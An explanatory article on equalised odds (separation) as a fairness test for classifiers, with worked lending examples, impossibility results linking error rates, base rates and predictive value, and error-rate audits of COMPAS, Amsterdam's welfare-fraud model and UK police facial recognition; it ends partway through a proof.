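# Equal Error Rates as a Test of Classifier Fairness: the Separation Criterion (Equalised Odds) and Averaged Gap Measures

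## What does separation require of a classifier?

Separation is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules or trained programs that sort people into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier can wrongly answer yes when the true answer is no, or no when the true answer is yes. Separation requires each kind of error to occur at the same rate in every protected group, meaning people who share an attribute, such as race, sex or age, that the decision should not depend on. Separation is often called equalised odds.

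Institutions now rely heavily on classifiers' predictions, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, hiring, online advertising and pretrial detention among the fields that use them. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness, which *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) reduces to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency. Separation sets two conditions, and a classifier can miss each by a different amount. Analysts often average the two amounts into one figure, as *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) does for lenders.

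### A table of loans

In Kozodoi and colleagues' setting, a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The true outcome Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. The bank uses data on past customers to build a model that gives higher scores to applicants who are more likely to repay, and it approves everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. Approval is the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1, and refusal is the negative prediction, Ŷ = 0. A is the applicant's group, either 0 or 1.

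Now take 100 applicants from each group, with invented numbers, and suppose that someone knows how every loan would have turned out, including the loans that the bank refused. (A real bank does not know this.)

| | Group 0, repay | Group 0, default | Group 1, repay | Group 1, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 72 | 4 | 45 | 10 |
| Refused | 8 | 16 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

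A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly belong to the positive class. Here that is the share who repay, 80% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier marks positive, which in lending means the share of defaulters whom the bank approves. It is 4 out of 20 in group 0 and 10 out of 50 in group 1, or 20% in both. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier marks negative, which here means the share of repayers whom the bank refuses. It is 8 out of 80 in group 0 and 5 out of 50 in group 1, or 10% in both. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 minus the FNR, so it is 90% in both groups. This classifier satisfies separation because both error rates are equal across the groups.

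The model satisfies separation even though it makes more mistakes in group 1, 15 against 12 in the other group. It misclassifies defaulters at a higher rate than people who repay, and group 1 has more defaulters. Separation requires equal error rates within each true outcome, which doesn't guarantee equal overall accuracy.

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes error rates by their denominators. FPR and FNR divide by the number of people with a given true outcome, whereas the false discovery rate and the false omission rate divide by the number who received a given prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry incorrectly defines the false positive rate as wrong positives over everyone predicted positive, which is the false discovery rate. In the table above, that quotient is 4 out of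 76 in group 0 and 10 out of 55 in group 1, or about 5% against 18%. Anyone who used this definition would conclude that the bank's false positive rates differ between the groups, when they are exactly equal.

### The formal statement

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalised odds as requiring the prediction Ŷ and the group A to be independent conditional on the true outcome Y. For example, if you know that a loan applicant would repay, learning her group gives you no more information about whether the bank approved her. The same is true if you know that she would default.

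For a yes/no classifier the definition reduces to the two error rates. Conditional independence means that the probability of each prediction, given each true outcome, is the same in both groups. That looks like four equations, one for each pairing of prediction and outcome. But approval and refusal exhaust the possibilities, so for any given outcome their probabilities add up to 1, and if one agrees across groups the other must too. Two equations remain:

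P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

The top line equates the groups' FPRs. The bottom line equates their TPRs, and therefore their FNRs.

Whether a classifier satisfies these equations depends only on each person's group, prediction and true outcome, not on the applicant's income or credit history or the inner workings of the model. Hardt and colleagues call this kind of criterion oblivious. A classifier can therefore fail without ever using the group. In a toy example from Zafar and colleagues, police decide which of three men and three women to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Their rule is to stop anyone who has a suspicious bulge in the clothing or is near a crime scene, so it treats any two people with the same features alike. It catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women, because she meets neither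 condition. The FNR is 0% for men and 50% for women.

A perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for everyone) always satisfies separation, because both error rates are zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, since making a classifier more accurate also makes separation easier to satisfy. Some useless classifiers also satisfy it. A bank that approves everybody has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0% in both groups, and a bank that tosses a coin has 50% for both rates in both groups.

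### Scores and ROC curves

A bank may change its threshold from one year to the next, so we can define separation for the score as well as for the decisions made at any one threshold. A score R satisfies separation if it is independent of A given Y.

A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its TPR on the vertical axis against its FPR on the horizontal axis for each threshold t. When t is above every score, the bank approves nobody and the point is at (0, 0). As t falls, the bank approves more repayers and more defaulters, and the point moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1), where everybody gets a loan. In the table above, both groups are at (0.20, 0.90).

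Hardt and colleagues show that a score satisfies separation if and only if the groups' ROC curves agree at every threshold. At threshold t, a curve's two coordinates are the shares of defaulters and of repayers who score above t. If the score is independent of group given the outcome, those shares are the same for every group at every t. Conversely, the shares above every t determine the whole distribution of scores among defaulters and among repayers, so if the shares always agree across groups, the distributions do too. The bank can therefore apply any single threshold to such a score and still satisfy separation.

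Satisfying separation at one threshold is much weaker than satisfying it at every threshold. Suppose the table came from a threshold of 60, and the bank raises it to 70. It then approves 60 of the 80 repayers in group 0 (75%) and 30 of the 50 in group 1 (60%). Separation held at 60, where the two curves met, but fails at 70, where they differ. For this reason, Kozodoi and colleagues define the criterion "at a cutoff", as does Chouldechova (2017) in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. A published finding that a scorecard satisfies separation usually concerns a single cut-off.

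Two groups' curves can trace the same line on the plot even when the score fails separation. If ten points are taken off everyone in group 1 on a score that satisfies separation, the group's line does not move, because the ordering of applicants within the group is unchanged. But each point on the line now corresponds to a threshold ten points lower, so a common threshold puts the two groups at different places on it. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching", and reserve "identical" for curves that agree at every threshold. With matching curves, the bank can still equalise the error rates, but only by setting a separate threshold for each group.

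### Independence and sufficiency

The two rival criteria compare different proportions from the same table. Independence, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive prediction, so the bank must approve the same fraction of each group regardless of the true outcomes. Sufficiency requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group. For yes/no decisions, this means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and that refused applicants would have done so too.

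Here are three models applied to the same 200 applicants. The one at the top is the bank's model from the first table.

| Model | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | FNR | FPR | Share approved | Repay, among approved | Would repay, among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 0 | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 10% | 20% | 76% | 95% | 33% |
| | 1 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10% | 20% | 55% | 82% | 11% |
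| Equal approvals | 0 | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 93% | 60% |
| | 1 | 46 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 8% | 28% | 60% | 77% | 10% |
| Equal repayment | 0 | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| | 1 | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 64% | 4% | 20% | 90% | 40% |

The equal-errors model satisfies separation but not independence or sufficiency. It approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it approves 76 people in the group with 80 repayers and 20 defaulters, and 55 in the group with 50 of each. The equal-approvals model satisfies only independence, and a repayer from group 0 is nearly four times as likely to be refused as one from group 1. The equal-repayment model satisfies only sufficiency, and it refuses 64% of the repayers in group 1. I chose these figures to make the differences large, but when base rates are unequal, the three criteria conflict for almost any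 classifier that makes mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues describe separation and sufficiency as reflecting different standpoints. In lending, separation groups people by what they go on to do, which is the applicant's view, while sufficiency groups them by the decision they received, which is all the bank knows when it decides.

Sufficiency for a score, rather than a decision, is closely tied to calibration within groups. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other value. Barocas and colleagues prove that any score satisfying sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by relabelling its values. For decisions, many authors test only half of the condition, that approved people repay at the same rate in every group. Chouldechova calls this "predictive parity", and Kozodoi and colleagues use it as their whole measure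 of sufficiency.

### Equal opportunity, and the criterion's other names

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only the TPR (equivalently the FNR) to be the same in every group. People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the approval rate for defaulters can differ between groups. If the equal-errors model approved 20 defaulters from group 1 instead of 10, the FPR there would rise to 40%, against 20% in group 0. Separation would fail, but equal opportunity would still hold.

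The term "equalised odds" comes from Hardt and colleagues' paper, but the idea is much older. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, specialists in educational and employment testing spent a decade trying to define when a test is fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace equal TPRs to Nancy Cole in 1973. They trace separation, which also requires equal true negative rates, to a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick, who were surveying possible criteria and did not recommend this one.

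The criterion has other names. Chouldechova calls it "error rate balance", and Barocas and colleagues' textbook calls it "separation". Zafar and colleagues, working at the same time as Hardt's team, write of avoiding "disparate mistreatment", a looser term that also covers overall error rates and error rates calculated among people who received the same prediction.

### What "positive" means

In the lending table, a positive prediction is what the applicant wants. A false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and applicants have most reason to resent this error. A false positive also harms the borrower, as Kozodoi and colleagues point out, because default leaves her in debt and makes later credit harder to get.

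In criminal risk assessment, "positive" usually refers to the unfavourable outcome instead. Chouldechova studies instruments that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where Y = 1 means reoffending and a positive prediction means "high risk", which may bring a higher bail or a longer sentence. The defendants with grounds for complaint are then the false positives, because they would not have reoffended. The coding also varies within lending. Barocas and colleagues warn that models of loan default commonly treat default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of FPR and FNR.

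Separation still holds if the positive and negative classes are swapped, because it requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups, and the swap only exchanges the two. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs, may not. When repayment is the positive class, the bank that approves 20 defaulters from group 1 has a TPR of 90% in both groups and satisfies equal opportunity. When default is the positive class, the TPR is the share of defaulters the bank turns away, which is 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, so the same decisions fail the criterion.

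The label "high risk" does not always lead to harm. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide who should receive help in staying out of trouble. A false negative from that tool can mean that a defendant goes without the help.

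## What differences in error rates have been found in systems in use?

Anyone with a system's predictions and a record of the actual outcomes can calculate its error rates for each group. Journalists have done this for a US risk score for defendants and a Dutch welfare model, and the UK's national measurement laboratory has done it for police facial recognition. In all three systems, the positive prediction is the unfavourable one. A false positive puts someone under unwarranted suspicion, and a false negative misses someone the system is meant to find.

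### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score, developed by Northpointe, that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Northpointe's software scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on their answers to a questionnaire, with 1 to 4 counting as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial.

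For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then matched names and dates of birth to the county's criminal records up to April 2016. It counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

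To calculate error rates, ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as positive predictions, because Northpointe told practitioners in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The calculation covered 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black, reoffended | Black, did not | White, reoffended | White, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
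| Medium or high risk | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

COMPAS gave medium or high risk scores to 44.85% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, nearly twice the rate for white defendants who did not reoffend (23.45%). These are its false positive rates. It gave low scores to 47.72% of white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 27.99% of Black defendants who did. These are its false negative rates. Overall accuracy hides these differences almost completely, because COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

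The result did not depend on the choice of cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labelled high risk. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime showed the same pattern. Its FPR was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its FNR was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants.

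Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the COMPAS score is racially biased. The company argued that the score has predictive parity, the half of sufficiency that concerns people who receive a positive prediction. ProPublica's counts support this fairly well. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read the label in much the same way for both groups. The gap was slightly wider among those scored low, of whom 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended. The difference between the sexes was larger, as ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

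Both sides' calculations were correct. In this sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The dispute prompted proofs that an imperfect classifier cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when groups have different base rates.

ProPublica mistakenly dropped people without a full two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2%, not the 45.1% in ProPublica's data. The mistake barely changed the FPR and FNR, because each is a share of people with the same true outcome. The extra reoffenders do not affect the FPR, and they affect the FNR only if they scored differently from the other reoffenders. They do inflate the figures Northpointe relied on, which are shares of everyone with a given score.

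The finding therefore led to an argument over which criterion matters. Northpointe saw no racial bias that needed correcting.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's officials saw unequal errors as a fault from the start and tried to remove them. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications and pick out which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

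The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

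The true outcome here was a human judgement. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For the rest, the caseworkers' opinion determined whether the model should have flagged them.

Lighthouse Reports gives the original model's FPR as 43.88% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 25.86% for Dutch applicants. The FNRs can be calculated from other shares that it published. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, 17.68% wrongly and therefore 35.36% rightly. Since the FPR was 43.88%, the wrongly flagged 17.68% came from the roughly 40% of non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. About 60% did merit it, and the model flagged only 35.36 of those 60 percentage points, an FNR of about 41%. The same calculation gives about 56% for Dutch applicants.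 The pattern is very similar to that of COMPAS, with more false accusations in one group and more undetected errors in the other.

The city chose to equalise the "false positive share" rather than these rates, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The gap looks smaller by this measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.68% against 13.70%). By FPR, which counts only applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, they were about 70% more likely to be flagged. The measures differ because, on the city's figures, a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong.

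The city reweighted the training data to close the gap. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and among cases that had not merited it, it did the opposite. Before the reweighting, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the false positive shares were almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who turn out to have done nothing wrong, grew substantially. The reweighting also widened the gap in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants, which was already higher for full-time parents.

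Before the live trial, the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register of algorithms that its Smart Check model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the gap returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. That November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

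Amsterdam then returned to its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city had also checked their decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city had abandoned the pilot because the model had unequal error rates of much the same kind.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

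British police try to identify unknown suspects by comparing images of them, for example from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports around 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025). Facial recognition software scores how closely each photograph resembles the suspect's image and returns those above a threshold as candidates for officers to review.

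The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test this software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory knew who was in every picture, so nobody had to judge the true outcome. It photographed 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and some from the police cadets, and mixed their pictures into about 180,000 custody photographs. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not. A false negative is a search that fails to return a person who is in the collection. A false positive is a search for an absent person that returns somebody else.

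National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results by ethnic group at several thresholds (the FNRs below are 100% minus its true positive rates):

| Threshold | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FPR, white | FNR, Asian | FNR, Black | FNR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
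| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The threshold determines which type of error differs between ethnic groups. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed Black people more often than white people, and white people more often than Asian people. At 0.80 it missed almost nobody, and nearly all the false positives came from searches for Asian and Black faces. Averages by ethnicity also hide differences within a group. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

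A false positive in this system harms the person the software returns by mistake, who is usually but not always from the same group as the person in the searched image. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the searched faces had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests.

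Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the proportion of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council went back to the old threshold the following month. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, a British Asian magazine, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public.

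The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office does state that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person's photograph is in the database. The laboratory measured an overall rate of 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the FPRs differ most.

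When the results came out in December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it had heard of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police reissued their training and guidance to the officers who use the database.

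The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on the product's own scale. Outside this range, error rates differed between groups. At a much stricter setting, the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black people, 4.8% of white people and 2.6% of Asian people. The range comes from mostly sharp, well-posed photographs, and the laboratory cautions that users may need to adjust the threshold when image quality changes.

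In November 2026 the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to the inspectorate's findings in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Officers had also searched with blurred images and with images that contained several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs corroboration, which weakened the safeguard on which the Home Office relied. The same month, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

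### Where the gaps come from

Very different mechanisms can produce the same error rates, so an audit can show that a gap exists without explaining its cause.

ProPublica tried to explain the racial gap in scores with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after the reporters adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person went on to reoffend. Those factors therefore do not fully explain the gap. The regression does not show which items on the questionnaire contribute to it, or whether arrests record crime equally well for both groups.

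Amsterdam's model initially wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often than Dutch people, while the city found that its caseworkers did the reverse. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained this way can absorb the investigators' prejudices. This could explain the model's bias if the investigators, whose findings supplied the training labels, erred differently from the caseworkers who did the first screening, but nobody has shown that they did.

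The reversal in the pilot is no easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice, so the threshold was probably too low for real applicants. That would explain the excess investigations but not, by itself, why the gap reversed, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause.

The facial recognition tests come closest to isolating a cause. The laboratory photographed volunteers of every group in the same ways and with the same cameras, so differences in how the police obtain images of suspects did not affect the pictures it searched for. The 180,000 custody photographs did come from the police, and any unevenness in them could have contributed to the false positives. But the Idemia algorithm, at the right threshold, made no errors for any group on the same collection, so the pictures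 held enough information to recognise everyone. This suggests that the cause was the Cognitec software the police were running, though the tests do not identify what in the software was responsible. The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update, for its article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias.

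## Why are equal false positive and false negative rates hard to obtain?

The Idemia algorithm had equal error rates across ethnic groups because it made no errors. That is possible in face recognition, where a sharp photograph contains enough information to identify a person. Nobody can know for certain who will repay a loan or commit another crime, so classifiers in lending and criminal justice always make some errors, rarely at the same rates in two groups. Much of the difficulty is mathematical and remains even when the data are accurate and the designers have no prejudice.

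### One threshold, different risks

Suppose that every loan applicant has either an 80% or a 40% chance of repaying, and that the bank's score gives each applicant's chance exactly. The bank approves everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.4. Half of group 0 scores 0.8, but only a fifth of group 1 does. For 100 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group 0, score 0.8 | Group 0, score 0.4 | Group 1, score 0.8 | Group 1, score 0.4 |
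|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Repay | 40 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Default | 10 | 30 | 4 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

In group 0 the bank approves 10 of the 40 defaulters, an FPR of 0.25, and refuses 20 of the 60 repayers, an FNR of 0.33. In group 1 it approves 4 of the 52 defaulters, an FPR of 0.08, and refuses 32 of the 48 repayers, an FNR of 0.67. A repayer in group 1 is twice as likely to be refused a loan as one in group 0.

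Yet the score is perfectly calibrated within each group, and the bank applies the same threshold to everyone without looking at group membership. The bank could not make fewer mistakes with the same information, because an applicant who scores 0.4 is more likely to default than to repay. The error rates differ because two thirds of group 1's repayers score 0.4, compared with one third of group 0's, and the bank cannot tell these repayers from the defaulters with the same score.

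Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. Marginal applicants are those at the threshold, and a single threshold holds them to the same standard in every group. But the FPR and FNR are averages over all defaulters and all repayers, including those far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

As the share of a group that scores 0.8 rises, its FPR rises and its FNR falls. The group with the higher base rate therefore has a higher FPR and a lower FNR, so the two gaps have opposite signs. COMPAS and Amsterdam's original model both had this pattern, although a biased score could also produce it.

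Barocas and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates. Error rates can also differ when base rates are equal. Suppose there is a third group in which half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. Its base rate is 60%, the same as group 0's, and the bank again approves the better half. It approves 5 of the 40 defaulters and refuses 15 of the 60 repayers, so the FPR is 0.125 and the FNR is 0.25. Both rates are lower than in group 0 because the bank's data separate good risks from bad ones better in the third group. This could happen if the third group had longer credit histories.

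### ROC curves that do not meet

Setting a separate threshold for each group often fails to achieve separation, as Hardt and colleagues explain. Separation requires every group to be at the same point in ROC space, so the groups' ROC curves have to meet there. They may meet only at the endpoints, where the bank refuses everyone or approves everyone. A meeting point elsewhere may still be unattractive to the bank, because it might have to turn away most repayers or accept far too many defaulters. With three or more groups, all of the curves have to pass through the same point.

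The ROC curve for the group with sharper data passes through (0.125, 0.75), while group 0's passes through (0.25, 0.67), so at these points the bank has lower false positive and false negative rates in the group with sharper data. No choice of thresholds makes both error rates equal across the groups unless the bank approves everyone or no one.

Real credit scores have a similar problem. Barocas and colleagues plotted ROC curves for a US credit score using 2003 Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people classified as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The curves have similar shapes, but the area under the white curve is noticeably larger than under the Black curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, so the score ranks white borrowers more accurately than Black ones.

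They then chose the most profitable threshold for each group, assuming that a default costs the lender six times what it earns from a repaid loan. At these thresholds, the lender approves creditworthy Asian applicants at twice the rate of creditworthy Black applicants. Yet people with the same score repaid at fairly similar rates whatever their race. As in the invented bank, scores that mean roughly the same thing in each group still lead to very different error rates.

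Thresholds are not the only possible rules. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, ask when any deterministic classifier can satisfy separation, meaning one that always gives the same answer to people with the same features and group. They prove that, leaving aside classifiers that give everyone the same answer, two conditions have to hold:

- Each answer must go to at least some members of every group.
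- For each true outcome, the feature combinations that receive a given answer must account for the same share of people in every group.

The second condition is separation written out for a deterministic classifier, one that makes no random choices. Each combination of features accounts for a fixed share of a group's repayers and a fixed share of its defaulters, and the classifier must approve either everyone with that combination or no one. The approved shares of repayers must add up to the same total in both groups, and so must the approved shares of defaulters. Training a model to be accurate does nothing to make these totals match.

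In the invented bank, the score is the only feature and takes two values, so each group has four possible deterministic rules. The bank can approve everyone, no one, only applicants who score 0.8, or only those who score 0.4. Approving only those who score 0.8 gives an FPR and TPR of (0.25, 0.67) in group 0 and (0.08, 0.33) in group 1. Approving only those who score 0.4 gives (0.75, 0.33) and (0.92, 0.67). No two of these four points match, so with these rules the bank can satisfy separation only by approving everyone or no one.

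Tang and Zhang give two similar examples with a single yes/no feature. In one, the feature is present in 30% of group 0's negatives and 80% of its positives, and in 70% of group 1's negatives and 20% of its positives. A classifier that predicts positive for members of group 0 who have the feature and members of group 1 who lack it has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. This works only because having the feature is exactly as informative in group 0 as lacking it is in group 1, and they see no reason to expect this in practice.

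The other example differs only in group 0's figures, which are now 40% of negatives and 60% of positives. The only deterministic classifiers that satisfy separation here are those that give everyone the same answer. Among useful deterministic classifiers, the same rule as before comes closest, with gaps of 10 percentage points in the FPR and 20 in the TPR.

The restriction matters most when the data are coarse. A bank with detailed records could usually make both totals agree by choosing the right subset of applicants, for example by approving people who score 0.4 only if their account number ends in 7. This amounts to a lottery, because the account number has nothing to do with repayment. The bank could also randomise openly. Tang and Zhang prove that a randomised classifier can satisfy separation without becoming useless, provided the original classifier has some predictive power in every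 group.

### The conflict with sufficiency

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a high-risk label meant much the same for Black and white defendants. But when base rates differ between the groups, such a label generally has unequal error rates. Chouldechova shows this with an equation that links the two error rates to the base rate, p, and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct.

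Take a group of N defendants, of whom pN reoffend. The instrument labels a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders as high risk, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. It also labels a share FPR of the other (1 − p)N defendants as high risk, so there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. Since a share PPV of all the positive predictions are correct, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

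(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their FPRs differ too. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 in both groups, and that 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other. The instrument correctly labels 325 reoffenders in the first group and 260 in the second. For 60% of the labels to be correct, it must also wrongly label about 217 people in the first group and 173 in the second. That is 43% of the 500 who did not reoffend in the first group, but 29% of the 600 in the second.

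A designer who instead equalises the error rates has to accept unequal PPVs. If the false positive and false negative rates are 35% in both groups, 65% of the high-risk labels are correct in the group with the higher base rate and 55% in the other. Base rates also differed in the COMPAS data, so no cut-off could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica.

The identity allows one exception. If the instrument never makes a false positive, the PPV is 1 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, whatever the base rates, and the FNRs can also be equal. But sufficiency also requires that people labelled low risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. Suppose the instrument labels half of the reoffenders in each group as high risk and nobody else. Sufficiency then fails, because 250 of the 750 people labelled low risk in the first group reoffend, or 33%, compared with 200 of 800 in the second, or 25%.

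#### The conflict for scores

Many instruments produce a probability rather than a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for such scores. The score should be calibrated within each group. People who truly belong to the positive class should have the same average score in each group, which is the counterpart of equal FNRs. People who truly belong to the negative class should also have the same average score in each group, which is the counterpart of equal FPRs.

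They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

The proof can be short. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate p. Call the average score x among negatives and y among positives, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to:

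1 − y = (1 − p)/p × x

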